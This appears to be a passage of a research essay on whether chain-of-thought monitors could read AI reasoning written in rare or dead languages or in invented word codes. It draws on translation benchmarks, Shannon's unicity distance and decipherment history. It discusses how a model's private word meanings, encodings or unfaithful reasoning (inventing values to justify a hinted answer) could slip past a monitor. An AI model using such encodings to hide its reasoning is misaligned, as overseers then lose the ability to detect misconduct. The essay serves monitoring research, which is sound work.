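If a model began to reason in Hausa or Coptic, a monitor could look up its words in a dictionary, which it can't do with o3's "Redwood". The monitor would only have to know the language, and Roger expects that other strong models would. Translation tests are the best available evidence of whether they do, because a model that can accurately translate a passage into English has understood at least its literal meaning.

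### Scoring a translation

Most tests compare a machine's translation with a reference translation written by a person. BLEU, the oldest of the common scores, counts how many runs of one to four words appear in both, and penalises translations that are too short. A newer score, chrF++, also counts shared runs of letters, so it gives some credit for "remained" where the reference has "remain". Both scores range from 0 to 100.

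Both scores can be too low. "Remove five, leaving thirty-one" means the same as "take away five and thirty-one remain", but the two have no two consecutive words in common. The scores can also be too high, which matters more for monitoring. Dropping the word "not" from a long sentence can reverse its meaning but hardly changes either score. BERTScore and COMET use neural networks to compare meanings instead, but they work poorly for many rare languages.

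The most informative method is also the slowest. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), specialists mark every error in a translation and grade it as minor, major or critical. One version gives this score:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / number of words

A 200-word passage with four minor errors and two major ones scores 93. One additional critical error lowers that to 80.5.

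### Living languages

The widest recent test is *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), in which two translation services and five language models translated 2,100 sentences, mostly about medicine and COVID-19, into English from 36 languages. The paper counts a system as usable for a language if it scores at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++. The table gives chrF++ scores for some of the languages and systems, with a dash where the system did not support the language.

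| Language | Google Translate | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 73.6 |
| Hindi | 76.8 | 74.5 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Swahili | 68.1 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 62.2 |
| Amharic | 61.0 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 56.1 |
| Hausa | 60.2 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 48.6 |
| Lingala | 47.9 | 39.1 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| Kanuri | 46.3 | 31.3 | 32.2 | – |
| Dinka | 33.6 | 18.7 | 30.7 | – |

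Scores fall slowly from Spanish to Hausa and steeply after that. The highest scores may be inflated because some test sentences come from Wikipedia and other public pages that the systems could have been trained on. Otherwise, the language models' scores probably underestimate what a good monitor could do in late 2026, because Bansal and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning to save time and money and used small Gemini and Claude models.

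As a check, four people compared samples of the English output with the references and rated each sentence from 1 to 5. They found critical errors in at most 2.4% of the sentences translated from Hindi, about 7% of those from Lingala, and between 7% and 11%, depending on the system, of those from Eritrean Tigrinya. For Dinka, three of the four raters found critical errors in more than half of Gemini's sentences.

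Some of these errors would be hard for a monitor to notice. Gemini translated one Nigerian Fulfulde sentence as "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll", while the reference translation was "Several measures are commonly used to quantify mortality." A Lingala sentence about Pakistan declining to evacuate its citizens from China became an announcement that Pakistan would launch a person into space with China. The space launch is absurd enough to raise doubts, but the claim about the death toll is a plausible accusation. A monitor that made a similar error when reading a chain of thought might report a fraud that the model never considered.

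Claude Haiku 4.5 was a poor translator, but it failed in a more useful way. For 62% of the Dinka sentences it output a refusal, typically on the grounds that it did not know the language well enough. A developer who sees a refusal can pass the text to a better reader, but would get no warning that a fluent translation was invented.

### Latin and Ancient Greek

Latin has a vast literature but relatively little parallel text. *Don't Teach Minerva* (2025) lists one collection of about 100,000 Latin–English sentence pairs and another of 63,000 from the Bible. GPT-4, now several generations old, scored 34.5 BLEU on sixteenth-century Latin, within the range that Bansal and colleagues count as understandable.

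Badly copied text causes much larger errors. *When Simpler Is Better* (2026) tests the translation of medieval manuscripts from images. The simplest system translated a line that should read "Then pressing with buckler and hard knees the breast of Cygnus" as "You, with a deceitful heart, always pondering cruel things." This happened partly because software misread the handwriting. A CoT monitor would avoid that problem because it receives exact digital text.

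The most careful study of any ancient language is on Greek. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translate 20 passages by the physician Galen. Half the passages came from a philosophical work with two modern English translations, and half from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. At least two specialists reviewed every translation without knowing which model had written it, and agreed on the errors.

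The models averaged 95.2 on the philosophical work and 79.9 on the recipes. Two recipe passages account for most of the gap. On one of them, Gemini scored 65.8, Claude scored 21.8, and GPT-5 scored zero, with 13 critical errors. Without those two passages, the recipes averaged 91.4. This suggests that the models can read Greek and don't just recall published translations. But Zainaldin and colleagues also found some signs of recall, since the wording of the philosophical translations was closer to the published versions.

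Passages with rarer terminology scored lower, and the correlation was nearly perfect (−0.97). The average also hides isolated mistakes. If one critical error fails a translation, only 43% of the recipe translations passed, compared with 87% of the philosophical ones. Automatic scores could not tell good translations from very good ones, so a developer couldn't rely on them to find these mistakes.

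This complicates monitoring, because ancient languages have no established words for much of what a monitor looks for. A model reasoning in ancient Greek about deleting a log file would have to borrow the English term, which would help the monitor, or use an old word in a new sense, which is the kind of rare usage that all three translators failed to handle.

### From Sanskrit to Sumerian

*Enhanced English-Sanskrit Translation using Multilingual NMT Approach* (2026) reports that models translate out of Sanskrit much better than into it, and a monitor only has to translate out of it. Scores for current models are harder to find. *Mitrasamgraha* (2026) provides a large Sanskrit–English dataset, but the commercial models it compares are old ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

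There is better evidence for Pali, a close relative of Sanskrit and the language of an early Buddhist canon. *PaliBench* (2026) compares model translations of 1,700 passages with three scholarly translations of each, to test whether a model differs from the scholars by more than they differ from one another. The best of ten models stayed within the scholars' range of variation on over 93% of passages. Depending on the model, between 3% and 40% of translations were outliers.

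Models read a rare or dead language much better when it has a well-documented relative. *MITRA* (2026) tested models on Sanskrit, Pali, Tibetan and Buddhist Chinese, and all of them did best on Buddhist Chinese, apparently because they already knew modern Chinese. But scholars still report mistakes in translations from Classical Chinese that would be worrying in a monitor, including missing subjects and objects, swapped pronouns and words credited to the wrong person (*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, 2026). Mistakes like these could let a monitor learn that someone altered a test but not whether it was the user or the model, which is the most important fact.

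Coptic, the last stage of the Egyptian language, is much harder. *Syntax as a Rosetta Stone* (Purushothama, Thronson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a monk whose tunic is so ragged that he could leave it outside for three days and nobody would take it. GPT-4.1 translated it as "So that his light would not shine before people", followed by an instruction not to do this at all. The answer sounds like scripture, perhaps because the model was guessing and much of the surviving translated Coptic is biblical.

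The same study shows how to improve a model that reads Coptic poorly without retraining it. Purushothama and colleagues added Coptic dictionary entries and an automatic grammatical analysis of each sentence to the prompt. The dictionary helped more than the grammar, and the combination worked best for models of every size tested. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, so newer, stronger models may need less help.

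For Akkadian, the language of Babylon and Assyria, *TabletCraft* (2026) reports a chrF++ score of 63.1 into English from a specialised model trained on 58,000 sentence pairs. That is higher than any system's score in the table above for Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers, but the tests use different texts, so the scores don't show that Akkadian is easier to read. A translator trained on Akkadian also learns the stock phrases of particular kinds of document. Systems trained on royal inscriptions do markedly worse on merchants' letters, even with a large dictionary. A chain of thought about software would be even less like the texts they were trained on.

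Sumerian is worse off, with less text and no known relatives from which a model could borrow. *SumTablets* (2026) considers it infeasible to train a language model on Sumerian from scratch. Its own test covers only transliteration, the step of turning cuneiform signs into Latin letters, so it gives no translation score to set beside the Akkadian one. (Scripts that nobody can read at all raise a different problem, because there is nothing to train or check a translator on.)

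### Learning a language from one book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers, has almost no presence on the web, so models can't have learned it in pretraining. In a test called Machine Translation from One Book, a model translates Kalamang using materials that *Cartridges* (2025) describes as a grammar, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations. When Tanzer and colleagues introduced the test, the best model scored 44.7 for translation into English on chrF, a close relative of chrF++. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6.

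*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) split the grammar book into its explanations and its example sentences, which come with English translations, and found that almost all the model's improvement came from the examples rather than the explanations. A later study of Manchu, which Purushothama and colleagues cite, had a similar result. Extracts from a grammar added little once the model had a dictionary and parallel sentences.

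A few hundred translated sentences and a word list fit easily into a prompt, and with them a model can roughly translate a language it couldn't read before. This should help monitors read reasoning in documented languages. It helps less with invented encodings, which lack this material.

### Safety classifiers and judges

A monitor also has to judge what it reads correctly. The nearest widely used tools are safety classifiers, small models that label text as safe or unsafe. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier meant for 100 languages but trained on only 13, all with plenty of text, on the theory that what it learns will carry over to similar languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that such classifiers can learn to raise the "unsafe" score just because text is in a non-Latin script. Its developers designed their training data to prevent this, but their outside test covers 17 languages that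 all have plenty of text online.

The translation study by Bansal and colleagues accidentally tested how content filters handle rarer languages. OpenAI's filters blocked harmless sentences from eight low-resource languages, at rates from 4% to 34%. The filters may have been at fault, or the models may have produced offensive mistranslations. The Lingala results suggest the filters were at fault, because three different GPT models lost almost the same number of sentences (578, 574 and 563 out of 2,100). If a CoT monitor wrongly flagged innocent reasoning in Lingala at the same rate of about 27%, its g-mean² could not exceed 0.73 even if it caught every case of misbehaviour.

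A developer could also treat a change of language as a warning sign. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives reasoning a legibility score of zero if it switches out of the prompt's language, even into English, because a monitor should flag an unexpected switch as an anomaly. The rule causes few problems while switches are rare, but it would have flagged the models that moved from Ukrainian to English, even though that switch made their reasoning easier for most monitors to read.

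No published experiment seems to have changed the language of the reasoning while keeping the misbehaviour the same, then measured how many more cases a monitor misses. The closest is *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, in which Onyame, Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models questions with misleading hints in 13 languages. When a model chose the hinted answer, its reasoning failed to reveal the hint's influence honestly in 95.9% of cases. The failures were most severe in low-resource languages, but the failure rate was close to the maximum for nearly every combination of model and language, which leaves little room to see an effect of language.

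That figure is also weak evidence of what a reader could catch. One type of hint was an instruction to compute the answer as (K + Q) mod 4, with no values given for K and Q. In one example, Qwen3-32B worked out the right answer, wrote that it should now apply the instruction, and invented values that produced the hinted answer. Onyame and colleagues count this as deception, and about two-thirds of the failures were of this general kind. But the instruction and the invented values both appear in the text, so a monitor looking for them could have found them.

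Another result suggests that reasoning in a rare language may be worth translating. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, replaced one word in a model's reasoning with its opposite and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer changed. On questions that mainly test knowledge, the edit affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. In English the models could often recall the answer and ignore the error, but in Yoruba they had to rely on what they had written. The effect did not appear on questions that mainly test reasoning. All four models were small, and only 35% of their Yoruba responses were valid enough to use, compared with 97% in English.

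### Whether a model that can reason in a language implies one that can read it

Roger's argument implies that if a model can reason in Yoruba, a similar model can read Yoruba. The two abilities are at least different in difficulty. To reason in a language, a model has to write it and then understand what it wrote, while a monitor only has to understand. The translation tests fit this, because nearly every system does better into English than out of it. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 60.7 from Amharic and 31.5 into it. (Some of that gap comes from comparing English text in one case with Amharic text in the other.)

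Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, giving open models the same multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. Models that were only asked to think in the language of the question often thought in English anyway, but they usually kept to that language when the researchers started their reasoning with a sentence in it. The table compares accuracy in the two conditions. Random guessing would score 25%.

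| Question language | R1-Llama-70B, mostly English reasoning | R1-Llama-70B, reasoning in the question's language | Qwen3-14B, mostly English reasoning | Qwen3-14B, reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84% | 86% | 77% | 71% |
| French | 76% | 78% | 72% | 64% |
| Bengali | 51% | 62% | 69% | 52% |
| Swahili | 63% | 62% | 48% | 24% |
| Yoruba | 40% | 36% | 42% | 20% |

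Qwen3-14B lost about half its accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba when it had to reason in those languages. Part of that loss is a side effect of the method, since adding the opening sentence lowered its accuracy by six points even in English. Having to reason in these languages hurt the larger model far less. Its accuracy fell by 44 points when the questions changed from English to Yoruba, and by only 4 more when it also had to reason in Yoruba.

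Most of the larger model's trouble with Yoruba therefore came from failing to understand the question. A model like this would be poor at both monitoring Yoruba reasoning and reasoning in Yoruba. The results include no model that reasons well in a language comparable models can't read, which is the case that would worry a developer.

Special training could in principle produce that combination. Scores drop little when a model reasons in another language that is well documented. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds a difference of only one or two points between English, French and German. Training can also keep the drop small for a language with less text. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the best version trained to reason in Greek scored 76.5 on questions in Greek, compared with 77.2 for the original model. The training changed the language the model reasoned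 in, but the original model's score shows that a peer without this training could already read Greek well enough to answer the questions.

The inference holds up well for human languages, as long as the monitor is about as capable as the model it monitors and both learned from similar text. It doesn't extend to private meanings. Being able to read every ordinary Yoruba sentence wouldn't be enough for a monitor to detect that another model had started using the Yoruba word for "market" to mean a grader.

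Zhao and colleagues also found that translating first can help even when the model reading the text knows the language. They used Google Translate to put reasoning written in Swahili and Telugu into English, then gave it to a model that had to answer from it. The model usually answered more accurately from the translation than from the original. The translations kept enough of the content to be useful, although these were school-level arithmetic problems, in which much of the content is numbers.

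### Weaker monitors and lossy translation

Developers often want a monitor that is cheaper than the model it watches, and the inference is less safe for such monitors because weaker models already miss part of what Astra writes in English. But size alone is a poor guide to how well a model reads rare languages. Excluding sentences that OpenAI's filters blocked, GPT-5.4-mini scored 58.9 on Hausa and 27.2 on Dinka, while the full-sized GPT-5.4 scored 60.4 and 26.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about ten points behind both on Hausa. A developer would have to test a monitor on the language in question.

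The cost of imperfect reading is easy to estimate. Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of misbehaving runs when the reasoning is in English and raises false alarms on 5% of innocent ones. The model then reasons in a rare language, and translation preserves the telling content 70% of the time. The share of misbehaving runs that the monitor catches becomes:

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645

The second term assumes that once translation has removed the evidence of misbehavior, a misbehaving run looks just like an innocent one, so the monitor flags it only at its usual false-alarm rate of 5%. If that rate stays the same for innocent runs, g-mean² falls from 0.855 to about 0.61.

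But a bad translation may look suspicious. If translation garbles 30% of all runs, and the monitor flags 30% of the garbled ones whether or not the model misbehaved, detection rises to 72% and false alarms to 12.5%. The resulting g-mean² is 0.63, hardly better than before. A translation that invents an innocent explanation would instead make the monitor less likely to flag a run, and could push detection below 64.5%.

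The 70% figure is only an illustration, but real values can be roughly estimated from the human ratings by Bansal and colleagues. The next table approximates the chance that a telling sentence survives translation with the share of Gemini's sentences that raters found usable (a score of at least 3 out of 5). The last column assumes that the reasoning contains three telling sentences, that the monitor needs only one of them, and that translation fails on each independently.

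| Language | Usable sentences | Detection with one telling sentence | Detection with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 99.4% | 89% | 90% |
| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | 85.1% | 77% | 90% |
| Lingala | 81.0% | 74% | 89% |
| Dinka | 22.7% | 24% | 51% |

Repetition almost removes the problem for Tigrinya and Lingala. A model that returns to its plan several times during a long task gives the translator several chances to get it right, which is one reason to expect long chains of thought to survive translation better than short ones. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that translation errors are independent. Galen's translators failed on particular rare words, and if the translator doesn't know the telling word, it may get it wrong all three times.

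## How much text an unknown code needs before it can be read

Translators of Lingala or Coptic can learn from a dictionary or some translated sentences. An invented encoding comes with neither, so a reader has only the coded text and a general knowledge of what people write. That isn't enough to read a short text, because a coded word such as KWB could stand for "six", "the" or any other word of three different letters. A longer text rules out most of the alternatives, because a wrong reading eventually produces nonsense. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out roughly how long the text has to be.

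### Counting the keys that still make sense

A key is the specific rule that turns ordinary text into coded text, such as a table with a substitute for each letter. Shannon assumes that the reader knows the type of code but not the key. The entropy of the key, H(K), measures this uncertainty in bits. If all keys are equally likely, H(K) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. A Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet, has 26 keys, so H(K) is 4.7 bits.

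Shannon picked a random starting point in a book, which fell inside the word "increases", and calculated how likely each Caesar shift was as he added letters. After three letters, four readings were still reasonably likely: "cre", "lan", "per" and "tiv". After four, the wrong reading "pern" had a probability of 63%, and the right one, "crea", had 37%. After five, only "creas" remained.

Wrong readings of a code can be ruled out because language is redundant. A letter drawn at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits of information. A letter of English text carries less, commonly estimated at 1.5 bits, because many letters are predictable from those before them, as "u" is after "q". The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy, D.

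There are 2^(4.7N) possible strings of N letters, and about 2^(1.5N) of them are sensible English. A random string is therefore sensible with a probability of about 2^(−DN). Now suppose the reader tries all 2^H(K) keys on the coded text, and each wrong key produces what is in effect a random string. The expected number of wrong keys that still give sensible text is:

2^H(K) × 2^(−DN) = 2^(H(K) − DN)

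This number falls to one when DN equals H(K), which gives the length that Shannon called the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D

The formula gives a U of only 1.5 letters for the Caesar cipher, but Shannon needed five to solve it. The estimate is too low because the formula treats D as constant, while the first few letters of a text are much harder to predict than later ones. This error matters less for codes that need more text.

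### A letter code and a word code

A simple substitution cipher gives each letter its own substitute. It has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so H(K) is about 88 bits and U is 88 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. By the same formula, about 22 million wrong keys still give sensible text after 20 letters. After 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key does so is about one in a trillion. Shannon reported that in practice the change from many sensible solutions to one happens between 20 and 30 letters.

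A reader who wants only the message, not the full key, needs less text. Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, collected every distinct passage of a given length from six novels and counted those whose pattern of repeated letters no other passage shared. At 18 letters, 99.2% of the 2.8 million passages had a unique pattern. An 18-letter passage leaves at least eight letters of the alphabet unused, and their substitutes can be arranged in at least 40,320 ways. The classical formula counts each arrangement as a different key, although they all give the same message. The 99.2% figure applies to a reader who knows the message comes from one of the six novels, but simple statistical models of English also reached 99% at 18 letters.

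An invented encoding would more likely replace words than letters, since models rarely write letter by letter. Suppose it gives each of 10,000 words its own symbol. There are 10,000! possible tables, so the key entropy H(K) is about 118,000 bits. If the redundancy D is 5 bits per word, the unicity distance U is about 24,000 words, the length of a short novella.

The value of 5 bits for D is an assumption, and probably a cautious one. A word drawn at random from 10,000 carries 13.3 bits. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used a language model to measure the information in 925 stories and found about 3.7 bits per token. At four tokens to three words, that is 4.9 bits per word, which would put D at 8.4 bits and U at about 14,000 words. But a reader with a half-solved code can't predict the text as well as the language model can. Scheibner,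 Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that English keeps getting more predictable as the preceding text grows to about 10,000 characters, and a decipherer has that much context only after correctly deciphering most of those characters.

Even 24,000 words is very little for a reasoning model. In *ExpThink*, responses averaged about 7,300 tokens before training shortened them, so five responses would be enough. At 50 tokens a second, one copy of a model writes 24,000 words in 11 minutes and about 3.2 million words in a day. If the redundancy were only 1 bit per word, it would still write enough text within an hour.

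The formula can also be used to check a proposed translation. Shannon advised trusting a solution if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, and being highly suspicious of it if the text is about as long or shorter. *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024) applies this test to a murderer's coded letter, whose estimated unicity distance was at most 152 characters. By the same test, a monitor that reads a single 2,000-word chain of thought in an unfamiliar word code could produce a fluent but completely wrong translation.

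### What the formula leaves out

Shannon applied his estimate to "the usual types of ciphers (not codes)", and by codes he meant systems that replace whole words. *Solving Historical Dictionary Codes with a Neural Language Model* (2020) describes such codes as very hard to break when the table stays secret. One reason is that wrong keys don't produce random strings. If two rare words are swapped in the table, almost all of the text still reads correctly.

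Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the hundredth most common word is a hundredth as common as the most common one. A text of 24,000 words would therefore contain about 4,800 of the 10,000 words, and 2,600 of those would occur once. With D at 5 bits, a single context rules out 31 of every 32 candidate meanings, which leaves about 300. A word has to occur about three times before only one meaning fits, even if the reader understands everything around it. About 1,200 words would occur that often. They would make up 81% of the text, but the word most important for monitoring, such as "falsify", could easily be among the rarer words. More text solves this problem, since the rarest word would occur three times, on average, in about 300,000 words, or a little over two hours of writing.

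Shannon also assumed that the decipherer had unlimited time. Nuhn and Ney (2013), in *Decipherment Complexity in 1:1 Substitution Ciphers*, proved that finding the best key is NP-hard even for a simple substitution and a language model based only on pairs of neighbouring symbols, so no known method can solve every case quickly as the number of symbols grows. People still solve letter ciphers for fun, because a good guess usually leads to a better one, but nobody could try 10,000! tables one by one.

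A code that changes with context needs far more text. If the meaning of each symbol depended on the word before it, with a separate table for each of the 10,000 words, the key would be 10,000 times as large, at nearly 150 megabytes. Reinforcement learning probably couldn't teach a model anything so complicated. If Roger's guess that training added one megabyte of information to R1-Zero is right, a reader who has the original model faces at most about 8 million bits of uncertainty, though longer training runs could add more. Terms that a model coins within a single chain of thought and never uses again are harder to decode, because the reader has only those few thousand words to work from.

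Redundancy depends on the author and the reader as well as the language. Astra's terse reasoning, which compressed poorly, probably has less of it. A reader who doesn't know what the author is writing about can also use less of it. If a monitor expects ordinary prose and the text is about an unfamiliar branch of engineering, correct readings will look less likely than they should. A loss of 2 bits per word would lower D from 5 to 3. Shannon thought only extreme errors of this kind would matter in practice. His example was a message between Martian invaders, where a reader's expectations would be almost worthless.

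The next table converts these cases into writing time for one copy of a model at 50 tokens a second.

| Code | Key | D | Text needed | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One substitute per letter | 88 bits | 3.2 bits per letter | 28 letters | Under a second |
| One symbol per word | 118,000 bits | 5 bits per word | 24,000 words | 11 minutes |
| The same, with an unfamiliar subject | 118,000 bits | 3 bits per word | 39,000 words | 18 minutes |
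| As complex as Roger's one megabyte | 8 million bits | 5 bits per word | 1.6 million words | 12 hours |
| A new table after each word | 1.2 billion bits | 5 bits per word | 240 million words | 10 weeks |

All these figures assume that the right key is among those the reader tries. This assumption fails if the languages don't match word for word. *A survey of neural-network-based methods utilising comparable data for finding translation equivalents* (2024) gives the simple example of English "the", which corresponds to "der", "die" and "das" in German. A reader can handle this by allowing more complicated keys. But if a model has formed a concept that English has no word for, no table of English words contains the right entry, and extra text only makes it clearer that every entry is wrong.

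If semantic drift had given 300 of the 10,000 words new meanings, and the reader didn't know which words had changed or what they now meant, the uncertainty would be only about 6,000 bits. In theory, 1,200 words of text would resolve it, provided the changed words occurred often enough. But this calculation assumes that wrong readings produce nonsense. "Redwood wrote this test" makes sense if "Redwood" has its ordinary meaning, Redwood Research, so any number of such sentences could fail to reveal that the word had changed meaning.

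### A theory of translation without parallel text

Shannon's formula doesn't cover translators that work on whole sentences, or languages whose speakers talk about different things. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) addresses both cases. The researchers wanted to know whether anyone could translate the clicks of sperm whales without a dictionary, even though whales don't talk about all the things people do.

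Their method uses a language model to score how plausible an English text is as a translation. It runs every candidate translator over the same untranslated texts and chooses the one whose output is most plausible overall. Suppose one candidate translates "reef" as "ocean basin". "I just returned from the ocean basin" is plausible, but a later sentence places many sea turtles there, and the language model gives that sentence a low probability because sea turtles don't live that deep.

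The theory assumes that the correct translator is among the candidates and that no two source texts have the same translation. It also assumes that the language model gives every correct translation a nonzero probability and that the texts are independent samples of one unchanging language. It doesn't require the two languages to have similar grammar.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for two simplified models of language. In the simpler one, a random share α of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Take a translator that gets a share ε of texts wrong. Each text exposes it with a probability of about αε, so it survives m texts with a probability of about e^(−αεm). If there are |Θ| candidates, the expected number of bad ones still in the running falls to one when:

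m = ln|Θ| / (αε)

The proved bound has the same form with larger constants, and a second proof shows that no method can do much better in the worst case. The number of texts needed grows with ln|Θ|, the logarithm of the number of candidate translators. Equivalently, it grows in proportion to the number of bits needed to specify one translator, so doubling the bits doubles the texts needed. This is the same as in Shannon's formula, with ln|Θ| in place of the entropy of the key.

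For the 10,000-word table, with half of all texts nonsense and a target error of 10%, the rough formula gives 1.6 million texts, and the proved bound guarantees success 99% of the time with about 10 million. Both figures are far more than 24,000 words because the model is crude and gets at most one bit of evidence from a whole text, namely whether its translation is nonsense. A more useful comparison is with ordinary learning, where a learner who had a correct translation of every text would need about 800,000 texts by the corresponding bound, a twelfth as many. In this model, then, the lack of parallel text increases the number of texts needed but doesn't change how that number grows.

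### Why a richer language can be easier

The second model treats a language as a network of facts. Each word is a point, and each sentence links two of them. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). A reader who knows no Welsh sees three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". Only sharks eat their own kind in the English list, so "siarc" must mean "shark". It follows from the third sentence that "eog" means "salmon", and then from the second that "bennog" means "herring". If the reader had only the second sentence, three translations would fit equally well.

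For this model, the error of the chosen translator is at most a constant times:

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

In this model, n is the number of English words, r is the number of words in the unknown language, m is the number of sentences, d is the average number of facts per English word, and α measures how closely the two languages agree about the facts. The second term shrinks as the reader collects more text, but the first shrinks only if the languages agree more or if each word appears in more facts. A richer language is easier to translate because fewer wrong dictionaries can preserve all its connections at once.

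This result is encouraging for monitors, since a model's reasoning about software or mathematics connects its terms in many ways. But it also means that a private term that appears in only one kind of sentence can stay ambiguous, however often that kind of sentence recurs. The experiments supporting the theorem used artificial languages of at most ten words, small enough to test every possible dictionary. Goldwasser and colleagues don't offer either model as an accurate picture of human language.

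A drifting model would meet some of the theory's assumptions better than whales do.

| Assumption | Would a drifting model satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The reader has plenty of text | Yes, by a wide margin |
| The language stays the same | Yes for a released model whose weights don't change, unless it coins terms as it goes; no during training |
| The texts are independent samples | Roughly, if they come from separate tasks |
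| Correct translations look possible to the language model | Mostly, since the model learned from human text and works on human tasks; doubtful for new concepts |
| The right translator is among the candidates | Likely for a fixed word code; unknown for anything more complicated |
| No two texts share a translation | No, if "watchers" and "scoreboard" can both mean a grader |
| Words combine in a regular way (second model only) | Probably, if the language grew out of English |
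| Computing time is unlimited | No |

The failure in the sixth row may do little harm, because a monitor doesn't need to know which of two words for a grader the model used. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a version of the method for translations that lose information, but they don't prove a bound for it. Computing time is a more serious gap. Their proofs show that the texts contain enough information to identify a good translator, but not whether any efficient method can find it.

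Choosing the most plausible translation could cause a monitor to miss misconduct. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. A language model trained mostly on examples of honest work may assign a higher probability to "check the log" than to "falsify the log". If the word for "falsify" is rare, the method could translate it as "check", and the translation would give the monitor no reason to doubt it.

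## What decipherment and unsupervised translation have achieved

Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs do not show whether anyone could find a good translator in a reasonable time. Past attempts are better evidence on that question. People and programs have read many texts without a dictionary or any translated sentences, but other texts remain unread after more than a century of attempts.

### How a program finds a key

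A statistical decipherment program starts with coded text and a model of the language the text is assumed to encode. It picks a random key, decodes the text, and uses the language model to score how much the result looks like real language. It then makes small changes to the key, keeping each one that raises the score, a method called hill climbing. For example, if a nearly finished key decodes one line as "thqee twelves make thiqty-six", swapping "q" and "r" gives "three twelves make thirty-six", which scores far higher.

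The search can get stuck on a wrong key that no single change improves. The usual remedy is to start again from another random key. If one start in a hundred leads to the right key, 300 starts have a 95% chance of finding it.

Kevin Knight, a computer scientist who led much of the early work on automatic decipherment, often used a different method called expectation-maximisation, or EM. Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, note that most early programs for man-made ciphers relied on it. Instead of committing to one key, an EM program keeps a table of probabilities for which symbol each letter turns into. In each round it weighs every possible reading of the text by its plausibility, given the language model and the current table. It then updates the table from those weighted readings:

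new probability that letter p becomes symbol c = (expected number of times p became c) / (expected number of times p occurred)

For example, a coded text might consist of two symbols, XY, in a language whose only letters are "q" and "u". The language model gives "qu" a probability of 70% and each of the other three readings 10%. At first the table makes X and Y equally likely for both letters, so it doesn't change these probabilities. The readings that start with "q" have a total probability of 80%, so after one update the table gives "q" an 80% chance of becoming X. It likewise gives "u" an 80% chance of becoming Y.

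| Reading of XY | At the start | After one update | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| qu | 70% | 93% | 99% |
| uq | 10% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| qq | 10% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| uu | 10% | 3.3% | 0.6% |

The program has reached 99% confidence from two symbols, when the evidence justified at most 70%. A decipherer's confidence is therefore unreliable on a short text.

### The Copiale and Zodiac ciphers

The Copiale cipher is an eighteenth-century manuscript of 105 pages and about 75,000 characters, written in a mixture of Roman letters and strange symbols. Knight, Beáta Megyesi and Christiane Schaefer deciphered it in 2011. The symbols encoded a German text describing the initiation rites of a secret society, and the Roman letters mostly marked the spaces between words. The three had first assumed that the Roman letters carried the message, and their program found nothing sensible in any of dozens of languages.

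Copiale is a homophonic cipher, which gives common letters several symbols each so that no symbol stands out by its frequency. A letter from the Thirty Years' War used up to eight symbols for E, according to Hiru News, and Michelle Waldispühl, the researcher who read it, had to go back and forth between a solving program and her own knowledge of old German. Copiale was easier in one respect, because it is long enough for a program to try one language after another. That search could not work, though, while the team was looking at the wrong symbols.

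(Old documents also pose a problem that a CoT monitor doesn't have, since someone must first copy out the handwriting. Kang, De Gregorio and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Decipher from Pixels*, use Copiale to study whether a program can skip that step.)

The Zodiac Killer's 340-character cipher took 51 years to solve because its layout was unknown. A married couple who saw his earlier cipher, a homophonic one of 408 characters, in the newspaper solved it in eight days. The later cipher looked similar, with 63 distinct symbols in a grid of 17 columns. *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* reports that hill-climbing programs easily solved test ciphers that imitated it but failed on the real one, so the killer had probably done something besides substituting symbols.

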